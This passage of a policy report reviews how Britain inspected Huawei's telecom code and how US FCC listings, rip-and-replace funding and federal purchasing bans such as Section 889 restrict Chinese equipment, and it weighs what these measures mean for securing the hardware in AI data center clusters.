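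Huawei supplied source code and hardware to the evaluators, who studied individual products. In Banbury, they also built copies of phone companies' networks to see how the products worked together. They aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. When they found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. In 2019 they found one so serious that they delayed giving Huawei the full details until British networks had had time to respond. That precaution would matter more today because the 2021 rule would probably require Huawei to report such flaws to the Chinese government.

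### Matching the code to the product

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. Reading the source code proves little if the vendor built the installed binary from different code. Huawei could have hidden a backdoor from the evaluators just by leaving it out of the source code it sent to Banbury.

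The usual solution is a repeatable build. The evaluator takes the source code and the vendor's tools, compiles the product independently, and compares the result with the binary that customers install. This works only if the same code and tools produce the same file every time, and often they don't. A compiler may insert the date or arrange the instructions differently depending on a setting on the engineer's computer. The NCSC therefore asked for "binary equivalence", which allows the two files to differ if the evaluators can easily explain the differences.

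A match is no evidence that the code is secure, as the board pointed out. It also doesn't rule out a malicious compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler can add a backdoor that appears nowhere in a program's source code. If the evaluators and Huawei both used such a compiler, both binaries would contain the backdoor and still match.

HCSEC first tried to match a product to its source code in 2011, but failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British phone companies had bought. In December 2016, Huawei promised to send the full code, and it did so the next year. All the new packages contained more code than the old ones, according to the board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018).

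The HCSEC Oversight Board had earlier concluded, in its *1st Annual Report* and again in its 2017 report, that the center's work gave assurance that the risks from Huawei had been "sufficiently mitigated". Those conclusions now look too generous, because the evaluators had been reading incomplete code.

By early 2018 Huawei had produced one repeatable build, for a piece of broadband equipment, and the board hoped to match every product by mid-2020. But no phone company could install that version, because it depended on other software that their networks didn't have. A year later, the board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) questioned whether the matching effort was worth continuing. The computers Huawei used to build its products contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its tools were long out of support, and components with the same version number could have different contents. Huawei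 itself may therefore not have known exactly what was in a given product.

The evaluators had matched eight builds by the end of 2019, so for those products they could at last be confident that they had inspected what British networks were running. But Huawei had managed this through a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. Huawei then promised to make all its official releases for British networks matchable from December 2020. The board's 2021 report, the last one published, again gave a figure of eight builds. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided to shelve the next one. It is therefore unclear whether Huawei kept its promise.

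### Hundreds of flaws

From 2018 to 2020 the board said it could provide only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks of using Huawei's equipment.

| Report | Year examined | Product evaluations | Flaws reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2017 | 27 | "A significant number" | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 2018 | 39 | Several hundred | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 2019 | 42 | Significantly more than in 2018 | Limited assurance |
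| 2021 | 2020 | 24 | No figure | No overall improvement in quality |

The NCSC attributed the rise in 2019 to better detection and a few badly written components, so the counts are a poor measure of whether Huawei's products were getting worse. The pandemic reduced the number of evaluations in 2020.

The most detailed findings concern the software in Huawei's 4G base stations. Evaluators compared two versions to see whether the company's promised improvements were working. The older one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, plus 304 partial copies. To fix a flaw in OpenSSL, an engineer would have had to find and update every affected copy. Huawei had cut these numbers to six full and 17 partial copies in the newer version, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

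The evaluators also counted unsafe memory functions, which copy data without checking that it fits in the space reserved for it. An attacker who sends too much data can overwrite neighboring memory and sometimes take control of the machine. On one circuit board that handled traffic from outside the network, the software called unsafe functions roughly 1,200 times, or in about one in eight of its calls to functions that copy data. Huawei's own rules prohibited them. In some places, programmers had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so that the source code would appear to follow the rules. The oversight board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice rather than fixing it.

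Huawei fixed specific problems when the British told it to. Many of its circuit boards ran an old operating system in which a flaw in one program could expose everything else on the board. By the end of 2020, only a quarter of the affected boards in Britain still needed attention, and Huawei had fixed all the flaws that HCSEC reported that year. In 2018 it promised to spend $2 billion over five years improving how it developed software, but the NCSC never saw a plan it found credible.

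### Bad engineering or sabotage

The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. It warned that many kinds of attacker could exploit the defects.

Huawei (2019) claimed that the 2019 report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors, but the report did not say that. The evaluators had judged only the flaws they found, and at the time they couldn't establish that they had the right source code for most products. IT World Canada also noted that the board did not address whether Chinese law could force Huawei to help the intelligence services, a question that reading code can't answer.

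In 2019 HCSEC found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment, in code that handled messages from customers. While fixing them, Huawei added a command that turned off the product's extra layers of protection. A saboteur might want such a command, but the NCSC attributed it to Huawei's poor process for fixing flaws. That explanation is more likely, given how much other careless work the evaluators had seen. But with so many careless mistakes, a backdoor disguised as one would have been hard to detect.

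John Gilmore, an American programmer and privacy campaigner, argued that HCSEC was finding security problems typical of the whole industry (Gilmore (2020), in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*). He may be right, because the board compared Huawei with good industry practice, which many companies don't follow, and Britain has published no similar inspection of Ericsson or Nokia. The reports are strong evidence that Huawei's software was bad, but they can't show that replacing it with a competitor's would make a network safer.

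### Why Britain changed its mind

In January 2020 Britain still thought it could manage the risk. Besides the 35% limit on Huawei's share of less sensitive equipment, the NCSC (2020) advised phone companies to keep Huawei out of the network core and to use a vendor like Huawei only under a plan the NCSC had designed. HCSEC was an essential part of that plan.

American sanctions then undermined it. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department had put Huawei on its Entity List, a list of foreign parties that exporters need a license to supply. Huawei coped by using stockpiled parts and chips it designed itself. In May 2020 the department cut off the supply of those chips by requiring a license to ship them to Huawei, even from a foreign factory, if the factory used American technology.

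The NCSC saw two problems for inspection. First, HCSEC belonged to a company on the Entity List, so Huawei might no longer be able to send it products and files legally. Huawei and the NCSC solved this in November 2020 by moving the center into a separate company. The second problem, which was harder to solve, was that Huawei would have to redesign its products around general-purpose chips or develop new chips with new design tools and factory equipment. The evaluators would then have to examine unfamiliar tools as well as the products, and the NCSC thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in the tools or the products.

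On July 14, 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson and his National Security Council banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year. They ordered phone companies to remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, as the law firm Baker McKenzie reported. The sanctions explain the ban on new equipment better than the removal order. They had not changed existing 5G equipment, so the NCSC's published analysis still covered it, and in that analysis the NCSC warned that removing Huawei from all British networks would be riskier than leaving it in. Pressure on ministers from Washington and from members of their own party probably also contributed to the decision.

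The order became legally binding only in October 2022, when the government sent directions to 35 network operators, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists earlier deadlines for the most sensitive equipment. Operators had to remove Huawei equipment from sites important to national security by January 28, 2023, and from the network core by the end of that year. They also had to reduce Huawei's share of full-fiber broadband networks to 35% by October 31, 2023. The deadlines let operators keep some Huawei equipment in those broadband networks because Nokia was the only other major supplier in 2020 and the NCSC did not want to depend on one company.

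Ofcom, the communications regulator, gathers information on whether operators are complying, under the *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003*. But neither Ofcom nor the government appears to have published a figure for how much Huawei 5G equipment remained in late 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the operators will meet the final deadline.

### Inspecting an AI server the same way

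HCSEC showed that a few dozen skilled people with access to source code can find serious flaws and get a reluctant vendor to fix them. The NCSC also learned enough about Huawei's products that it could have told the company how to repair them in an emergency. A buyer of AI servers would gain a lot from similar knowledge of the firmware in management controllers and network cards.

Getting the code would be harder, because each of the companies that write an AI server's firmware would have to agree. Huawei opened its code to the British because they could shut it out of their market. Few customers can make demands of Nvidia while its GPUs are scarce, though a government or one of the largest cloud companies might succeed. Buyers would do best to require repeatable builds in the original contract, since Huawei found them difficult to add later.

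Standard hardware would make inspection easier. In 2019 British phone companies were using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station software, and HCSEC had to analyze each one. Many frontier clusters use nearly identical Nvidia racks, so one inspection could serve many buyers, except where a cloud company has substituted its own management module. But inspectors would have to check every firmware update before anyone installed it. Examining each product every two years, as HCSEC aimed to do, would leave most updates unchecked.

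The British method also assumed that the vendor was the main danger. With an AI server, a contract manufacturer's staff could alter the firmware while loading it, and inspectors would miss the change if they checked only that Nvidia's official release matched its source code. Someone would also have to compare the firmware on each delivered machine with that release, using a tool whose results the altered firmware couldn't falsify.

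Chips are even harder to inspect than software, because an inspector can't compile a second copy of a processor and compare the two. When HCSEC began examining products that Huawei had redesigned to avoid American parts, it found that it would need much more hardware analysis to reach the same confidence, so it might have to inspect fewer products.

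## The US ban on new equipment and the removal of old equipment

While Britain spent a decade inspecting Huawei's products, the United States has mainly tried to keep such products off the market, using an approval system it created to stop electronic devices from interfering with radio signals. The system now blocks a growing range of foreign-made electronics but hardly affects the servers in a frontier cluster. The government has also paid smaller phone and internet companies to remove Chinese equipment they already had, which has taken longer and cost far more than officials first expected.

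### How a listing becomes a ban

Almost any device with digital circuits gives off some radio energy. In 1968 Congress gave the FCC power over the manufacture, import and sale of devices that might cause interference. Until then the agency could act only against their users. Most electronics now need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. Phones and other transmitters need certification, in which a private body reviews test results on the FCC's behalf. Most servers emit radio energy only as a by-product, so their suppliers can test them and sign a declaration that they meet the rules, without applying to the FCC.

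Under a 2019 law, the FCC publishes the Covered List but can't add equipment on its own initiative. Congress or a qualifying executive branch body must first determine that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC then lists it without reconsidering the evidence, usually on the next business day, as Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tip of the Spear*. Listed equipment can't get a new FCC authorization, so new models can't legally enter the market. Models the FCC has already authorized stay on sale unless it takes a further step.

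Companies find these listings hard to challenge. An FCC bureau usually announces them, and the agency has argued that a company must ask the commissioners to review the bureau's decision before going to court. A ban could therefore be in force long before a judge considers whether it is justified.

### From named companies to whole categories

The first list, in March 2021, named five Chinese companies. It covered all telecom and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It covered equipment from the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the two-way radio maker Hytera only for certain uses, such as public safety and the security of government buildings. The FCC stopped authorizing new models of this equipment in November 2022 and has since widened the restrictions several times.

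| Date of decision | What the FCC restricted | Type of restriction |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | New equipment from the listed companies | Vendor |
| October 2025 | New products from any company that contain a listed company's radio module | Vendor |
| December 2025 | New foreign-made drones and critical drone parts | Location |
| March 2026 | New foreign-made consumer routers | Location |
| June 2026 | Import and sale of older models from companies listed by 2024 | Vendor |
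| July 2026 | New products from any company that contain a listed company's "logic-bearing" parts | Vendor |

A radio module is a ready-made transmitter that manufacturers build into their own products. The October 2025 order also clarified the term "produced by" so that a listed company couldn't escape the ban by rebranding a product or making only part of it (FCC, 2025).

Drones were the first products the FCC listed because of where they were made. In July 2026 it added power inverters and advanced robots made abroad. These restrictions apply to every foreign country, although Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that they are widely understood to target China.

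A practical argument for such a broad rule is that a ban on Chinese-made routers would have missed TP-Link, a company with Chinese origins whose American business is based in California and builds routers in Vietnam. The router listing mainly affected TP-Link, according to *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. But the listing also affected American companies that build their routers abroad, such as Netgear, which needed an exemption for its new models.

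The June 2026 decision closed a gap in the original ban, which had let listed companies keep selling any model authorized before November 2022. FDD told the FCC that these older models were often functionally identical to the banned ones. Camera installers objected to the cost, and 22 of them used the same template. One small firm said Hikvision products accounted for all its revenue. The FCC replied in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026) that lost sales did not outweigh national security. It also cited CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, which said alternatives were available. The ban took effect on July 16, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban Expanded by FCC*. People who already own the equipment can keep using it.

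### Logic-bearing parts

Until October 13, 2026, a company could get a product authorized even if it contained a Huawei processor. The July order ended this for new products that the chip's maker couldn't get authorized itself. For example, Huawei can't get a new network switch authorized, so no other company can get one authorized if it contains a Huawei processor. Products that already have authorization can stay on sale, and the FCC exempted applications that were pending when the rule took effect.

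A part is logic-bearing if it uses digital techniques and generates timing signals at more than 9,000 pulses a second. Parts that use radio energy to process data also count. The FCC adapted the definition from its existing one for digital devices. It chose 9,000 because that is the lowest frequency at which it regulates interference, so the threshold reflects the limit of its legal authority rather than an estimate of danger. Server chips run at hundreds of millions or billions of cycles a second, so nearly every digital chip qualifies.

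The FCC gives management controllers as an example of parts that contain logic. Two supporters of the rule also named optical transceivers and printed circuit boards. A board with chips on it would qualify, but a bare one presumably wouldn't, because it generates no timing signals. A plain battery is exempt, but the electronics that manage it probably aren't.

CTIA wanted the FCC to restrict only parts that can redirect users' data or see it. The FCC replied that a compromised encryption chip might do neither and still be dangerous, and that hackers have used compromised modems to erase data and cut off communications. This is a good answer, especially for a frontier cluster, where an attacker may only want to stop a training run. But the attack the FCC cited, on satellite modems in Europe in 2022, is an odd example because a vendor restriction would not have helped. The modems came from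 an American company, and the hackers got in through the network used to manage them.

The FCC first used the component rule on October 22 to block a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter. Both contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. HiSilicon markets its products as "designed for the surveillance market", with built-in detection of human faces, according to *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026). The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, called the two devices potential spyware. But face detection is common in camera chips, and the rule doesn't require the FCC to show that a particular chip has done anything improper.

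Manufacturers may struggle to comply because nobody publishes a full list of the companies whose parts trigger the ban, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *Covered List Roundup*. Parts from Huawei's subsidiaries and affiliates trigger it, as do parts from Huawei itself. The FCC answers such complaints by saying that manufacturers should already know what is in their products, and that NIST recommends keeping a list of parts for this purpose.

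The FCC may soon require companies to submit hardware and software parts lists when they apply for certification, under a proposal described in another Wiley alert, *FCC Expands Covered List Prohibitions to Devices with Certain Logic-Bearing Hardware Components* (2026). The FCC has also proposed extending the ban to all parts, software and firmware from listed companies. Parts lists would help buyers find a suspect component quickly, but they would not reveal a component that someone at the factory had secretly swapped.

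### The 65% test and conditional approvals

A location restriction must define where a product comes from when its parts come from many countries. The FCC has temporarily exempted drones that count as domestic under the Buy American standard for federal purchases. To qualify, a manufacturer must make the drone in the United States, and American-made parts must account for more than 65% of the cost of all its parts, rising to 75% in 2029. According to Goel and colleagues, the FCC's location-based listings have generally adopted similar domestic-content thresholds, though a product that passes one government test may not pass another.

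This test would give strange results for AI servers, because chips make up most of a rack's value. A rack that Foxconn assembled in Houston around Taiwanese-made GPUs would almost certainly fail. A rack with American-made GPUs and memory could pass even if its management controller came from China, because that chip costs very little compared with a GPU, though it would be very useful to an attacker.

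Companies whose products count as foreign-made can ask the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, which exempts particular products for a limited time. In April 2026, the FCC removed certain routers from Netgear, Adtran and Amazon's eero brand from the list after the Pentagon approved them. Goel and colleagues describe the process as a chance to show that a product doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. According to *Covered List Roundup*, applicants must also commit to a plan for moving production to the United States. Such a plan is not evidence that the routers a company imports today are safe, so a conditional approval provides little assurance unless the agencies also examine the product.

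The FCC has also had to make exceptions to its October 2025 rules, which barred changes, including firmware updates, to equipment that had become covered. It waived this restriction when it listed foreign drones and routers, because otherwise owners would have been left with security flaws that nobody could legally fix. The waivers now last until 2029. The FCC allowed some hardware changes to older router models for a year, because shortages were forcing manufacturers to use different parts.

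Any listing of data center equipment would need similar waivers, because operators install firmware updates throughout a cluster's life. But such a waiver also lets the distrusted vendor keep changing the firmware.

### What the rules reach in an AI cluster

The FCC's rules apply most clearly to a cluster's network equipment. An operator can't buy a new switch model from Huawei or ZTE, or another company's new switch that contains a HiSilicon chip. The restriction probably makes little difference, because large American cloud companies already avoid Huawei and ZTE.

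Servers need FCC authorization too, but the entries for Huawei and ZTE cover telecom and video surveillance equipment, not computers in general. The FCC said it would apply the component rule only to parts inside communications equipment. A network card probably counts as communications equipment, but it is unclear whether a whole GPU server does. This uncertainty matters less because the list doesn't include any of the big Taiwanese contract manufacturers or ASPEED, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's server management controllers.

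None of the location restrictions covers AI servers or data center switches. The router listing doesn't include them because the FCC defines "routers" as consumer-grade devices intended mainly for homes. A Taiwanese company could therefore build an AI server in mainland China and ship it to Texas without breaking these rules. Other data center equipment, such as cameras and power inverters, is more likely to fall under them, and the draft ban on Chinese optical transceivers would be the first listing aimed specifically at data centers.

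In July the FCC declined to adopt a much broader rule. David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, wanted it to ban parts from any company owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. They thought the danger was especially great in data centers. The rule would have covered Innolight's transceivers and might also have covered parts from Foxconn's mainland subsidiaries. The FCC said the proposal had little support among commenters and would be enormously difficult to carry out, though it could return to the idea.

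A single new determination could still greatly extend the existing rule. The policy analyst Chris McGuire asked the FCC to list the Chinese chipmakers that Congress singled out in federal purchasing law, including makers of memory and storage chips. The FCC replied that it had no authority to list them itself. But if a security body made a determination about these companies' communications equipment, the component rule would also block other companies' new communications equipment that contained their chips.

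Such a listing would affect AI clusters sooner than homes. A popular home router can stay on sale for years under its original authorization. Nvidia introduces a new rack design roughly every year, so a ban that applied only to new models would reach most new clusters within a year or two.

### Security or industrial policy

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, objects that the restrictions are too broad. CCIA (2026) estimated that the FCC's 2026 actions could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the agency adopts its pending proposals. Project DisCo, the association's blog, put the cost of the location restrictions at about $4.4 billion. If the two estimates are comparable, location restrictions account for more than four-fifths of the cost of the actions taken so far. The association has reason to estimate high because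 its members would pay much of this cost, but the proportion is plausible because location restrictions also exclude goods from friendly countries.

Project DisCo argues that equipment from a close ally doesn't pose the same danger as equipment from a hostile country. That is true of the risk that a government will order a vendor to cooperate. The argument is weaker for the risk from insiders, since an intelligence service could recruit a worker at a Taiwanese or Mexican factory. But it could also recruit one in Texas, and the FCC's rules don't restrict products made there by companies that aren't on the list.

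The FCC defended the cost of its component rule by arguing that manufacturers should pay to check which chips are inside their products because customers can't see them. This is persuasive for parts from named companies, but it doesn't address Project DisCo's complaint about goods from allies. That complaint is really about the security agencies, which decide what the FCC must list.

Some of the agencies' decisions look more like industrial policy. In August 2026 the Pentagon decided that foreign-made inverters eligible for a tax credit for domestic production did not pose the risks it had identified in July. The FCC removed them from the list, and *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) described this as a reversal. Eligibility for a tax credit has no obvious bearing on whether an inverter's firmware is safe. Goel and colleagues, who advise companies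 on these rules, call the FCC the "tip of the spear" for security-driven industrial policy.

The two aims overlap, because American factories would make the country less dependent on China and would be easier for American officials to inspect. But officials who grant exemptions in return for investment are not measuring the risk of tampering, so an exemption is not evidence that a product is safe.

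Courts have limited the FCC only slightly. Hikvision and Dahua challenged the 2022 rules, and in 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of them. The rules ban the two companies' cameras from "critical infrastructure", among other places, and the court struck down only the definition of that term, which it called "unjustifiably broad". In July 2026 the FCC adopted a narrower definition from the Patriot Act and dropped wording that had included systems "connected to" such infrastructure.

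After the ruling, the companies still could not get new cameras authorized for permitted uses, such as in shops. The FCC first had to approve their plans for keeping the cameras out of prohibited places, and it approved no plans while the definition was in dispute. As a result, a ban that Congress had limited to certain uses blocked all their new models for more than three years. Hikvision has also challenged the October 2025 rules, and that case was still pending in June 2026.

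In September 2026, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee that oversees the FCC introduced a bill to increase oversight of the FCC's Covered List (Neenan 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*). A week later, the FCC's chairman defended the way he had expanded the list (Neenan 2026, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*).

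### Rip and replace

The 2019 law that created the Covered List also created a program, usually called rip and replace, to pay smaller phone and internet companies to remove, replace and destroy their Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress provided $1.9 billion, which seemed enough when the estimated cost was $1.8 billion. By February 2022, the estimate had risen to $5.6 billion, according to Techdirt's *Surprise* (2022). After reviewing the applications, the FCC accepted $4.98 billion of costs as reasonable, which left a shortfall of $3.08 billion.

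For almost three years, the companies had funding for only about 40% of their approved costs. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury, and by May 2025 the agency had started paying it out. The FCC then auctioned radio spectrum to repay the loan. The auction raised about $3.5 billion, and up to $3.3 billion of it will go to the Treasury, as Stan (2026) reported in *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B to pay for ripping out*.

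The extra money helped companies finish 53 of the program's 126 main projects, or 42%, by June 2026, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). That was up from 13 six months earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). But the deadline for all 126 had been May 8, and the FCC had to give most of the remaining companies more time. It granted further extensions in September. By the end of May, the FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims, or 30% of the accepted costs, but approved claims lag behind spending because companies claim the money after they spend it. The FCC's next progress report is due in mid-December 2026.

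Companies faced other obstacles besides a lack of money. In the latest updates, about 35% reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months before. Others lacked workers, waited for permits to work on federal land or lost time to bad weather. Some of these problems may have grown because the FCC funded all the companies at once, leaving them to compete for the same equipment and crews.

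The FCC also has difficulty confirming that companies have destroyed the equipment they removed. Equipment that nobody can account for could end up in someone else's network. A Utah internet provider admitted that it couldn't confirm it had properly destroyed its Huawei equipment and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty for another company, which had refused to let inspectors into two sites.

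Finishing all 126 projects would not remove every distrusted product from American networks. FDD (2026) told the FCC that thousands of authorized devices containing parts from listed companies remain installed across the country. DiMolfetta (2026) reports that a House investigation found Chinese telecom companies have also kept footholds in American networks despite federal crackdowns.

Removing a distrusted part from an AI cluster would be easier in some ways than removing one from a rural phone company's network, because the equipment is in one building, often with technicians on site every day, and the owner is usually far richer. But the owner might have to replace a huge number of parts, since a single cluster can contain thousands of optical transceivers and every compute tray has a management module. If a security agency distrusted a common part, the largest AI companies would all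 want replacements at the same time, and they would have to shut down expensive machines to install them.

A doubtful part is cheapest to exclude before a manufacturer settles on a design. Once the part is in many clusters, regulators will probably do what the FCC did in June 2026 and stop new sales while letting owners keep what they have. Ordering removal might not achieve much more. The rip-and-replace program has been going for about as long as cloud companies expect a server to last, so a removal program that slow would reach many AI servers only when their owners were about to replace them anyway.

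## Federal purchasing bans and the Commerce Department's power to block transactions

The FCC controls which equipment can enter the American market. As a customer, the government can also refuse to do business with companies that install equipment it distrusts. The Commerce Department can prohibit private purchases of technology from companies tied to a foreign adversary. This power could cover far more of a frontier cluster than the purchasing bans do, but the department has rarely used it. News emerged in early 2026 that it had shelved a measure on Chinese data center equipment.

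### What Section 889 prohibits

Section 889 names five Chinese companies. According to Price Reporter's *Prohibited Telecommunications Equipment Clause (FAR 52.204-25)*, it covers telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and video surveillance and telecom equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. For the last three, the law covers only equipment used for certain purposes, such as public safety and guarding critical infrastructure, and the FCC's Covered List has the same limits. The Pentagon can add other companies connected to the Chinese government, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

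The law has two main parts. Part A bars agencies from buying equipment or services that use the five companies' products as a "substantial or essential component" of a system. It took effect on August 13, 2019, under a rule from DoD, GSA and NASA (2019), the three agencies that write federal purchasing rules.

Part B followed a year later, under DoD, GSA and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020). It bars agencies from signing, extending or renewing a contract with any company that itself uses such equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. Price Reporter warns that use anywhere in the world can count.

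Part B makes Section 889 important for AI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and a Huawei router in one of their Singapore data centers could jeopardize it. A law about government purchases therefore limits which vendors can supply companies that own much of the world's AI computing.

The standard contract clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021), defines a substantial or essential component as one "necessary for the proper function or performance" of equipment, a system or a service. A cheap part can easily meet that definition. The main exception is for telecom equipment that can't redirect or inspect users' data. A second exception covers services that connect to a third party's network, such as roaming. Without it,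 an American phone company might lose its federal contracts because its customers made calls in a country whose networks use Huawei equipment.

Before declaring that it doesn't use the banned equipment, a company must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means checking the information it already has about who made its equipment. It doesn't have to carry out an audit. This keeps the rule affordable for small contractors, but companies with poor records are less likely to find a problem. The inquiry also covers only the maker's identity, so it would not reveal tampering with a switch from an American company.

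### A banned switch in a data center

Suppose a cloud company that hosts email for a federal agency buys a smaller competitor and finds a Huawei switch in one of its data centers near Amsterdam. The switch directs users' data, so the exception doesn't apply, and the building's network can't work without it.

If the agency's email passes through the switch, the agency is buying a service that depends on banned equipment, which Part A prohibits. If only private customers use the building, Part A doesn't apply, but Part B still does because the cloud company itself uses the switch.

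The company must report the switch and its supplier, brand and model to the agency within one business day. Within ten more business days, it must describe how it is addressing the problem and how it will prevent another one. The contract doesn't end automatically, but the agency can't extend or renew it while the company still uses the switch. Hiding the switch would be riskier than reporting it, because a false declaration to the government can lead to a fraud case.

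A waiver from Part B is unlikely. Agency heads could grant temporary waivers only until August 2022, and now only the Director of National Intelligence can grant one. If the problem is a single switch, unplugging it is more practical than seeking a waiver.

It is less clear whether the ban covers a Hikvision camera at a data center. A data center is arguably critical infrastructure, so a cautious contractor would treat the camera as banned. But many cloud companies rent space in other companies' buildings, and if the landlord owns the camera, it is unclear whether the tenant "uses" it, because the clause doesn't define the word.

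| What the cloud company finds | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei switch carrying a federal agency's data | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Huawei switch serving only private customers | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Its own Hikvision camera, in a building with only private customers | Allowed | Probably prohibited |
| A landlord's Hikvision camera in such a building | Allowed | Unclear |
| Huawei switch at a subsidiary that has no federal contracts | Allowed | Probably allowed |

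The subsidiary probably isn't covered, because Part B applies to the company that signs the federal contract. In 2020 the agencies considered extending it to American parent companies, subsidiaries and affiliates, but the clause doesn't cover them. A company could therefore keep its federal business in one legal entity and equipment from distrusted vendors in another, as long as the first doesn't depend on the second.

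AI developers that rent their computing are in a similar position to the cloud company. In 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a developer with such a contract rented computing in a data center that depended on a Huawei switch, it would be using a service that uses banned equipment. Its reasonable inquiry might consist of asking the cloud company.

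Section 889 has probably helped keep Huawei and ZTE out of American companies' clusters, including those abroad. It doesn't cover most of the Chinese parts in those clusters, because it doesn't name the companies that make them.

### Banned chips

Section 5949 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023 extends the purchasing bans to chips. From December 23, 2027, agencies can't buy electronic products or services that include chips from three Chinese companies: SMIC, which makes chips that other companies design; CXMT, which makes memory; and YMTC, which makes flash storage. The US government can add other chip companies it finds are connected to the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

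The agencies proposed detailed rules in February 2026, and the law firm Wiley describes them in *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* (2026). US intelligence agencies worry that Chinese companies could build backdoors into chips or add malicious firmware during production. Because SMIC makes chips for other companies, a chip with an American or Taiwanese brand could fall under the ban.

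The proposal covers even very small purchases and ordinary commercial products. It also covers cloud services, because it defines an "electronic service" as any service that uses electronic products. But it has no equivalent of Part B, so a cloud company could apparently keep CXMT memory in its servers for private customers, as long as it doesn't use those servers for the services it sells to the government.

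The government estimates the cost at $1.86 billion over ten years, including about $530 million in the first year. Businesses would pay nearly all of it to search their supply chains and redesign products. Officials considered requiring contractors to trace the origin of every chip and asking for hardware parts lists. They rejected these options, which would have produced the best information, because too few companies use such lists and they judged the extra cost too high. A contractor can rely on its suppliers' certificates without an audit unless it has reason to doubt them.

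The reporting rules are better designed because they limit the liability that would otherwise give contractors a good reason not to look for banned chips. A contractor that finds or suspects a banned chip must report it within 72 hours. It is protected from civil liability for reporting another company's product, but if it made the product itself, it gets that protection only after a thorough, documented effort to find and remove such chips.

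Agencies can keep equipment they already have and continue to buy spare parts for it. Until December 2028, they can also buy commercial products that have no alternative, and agency heads can grant renewable two-year waivers. These exceptions are sensible if the aim is to move gradually away from Chinese chips, but harder to defend if officials believe that a particular chip contains a backdoor.

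### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The definition includes companies that contribute to China's defense industry through its policy of combining military and civilian technology, so a company can be on the list without making weapons.

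At first the list mainly harmed companies' reputations. On June 30, 2026, the law began barring the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies. From June 30, 2027, it also bars the Pentagon from buying their finished products through other suppliers. The law exempts components, so the Pentagon could probably still buy an American switch with a listed company's optical transceivers already installed.

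That exemption matters because the list now includes the largest transceiver maker, Innolight, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). The Pentagon has handled the list erratically, posting an updated version in February 2026 and withdrawing it the same day.

None of this prevents private companies from buying from Innolight, although supporters of an FCC ban have cited the listing.

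### The defense bill for 2027

Congress is considering further restrictions in the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

One House provision would apply to private data centers on military land. Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026) reports that it would bar companies leasing the land from installing or operating equipment with certain circuit boards, advanced chips and other components that the Pentagon considers risky because of where they were made. The Army warned that the provision could jeopardize more than $1.3 billion in planned private investment.

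The government would impose this location restriction as a landlord. The restriction could cover an AI company that sells nothing to the government, and it might affect servers the company already owns, because it applies to operating equipment as well as installing it. But it could exclude a well-tested board from a trusted company's Chinese factory while allowing an untested board from somewhere else.

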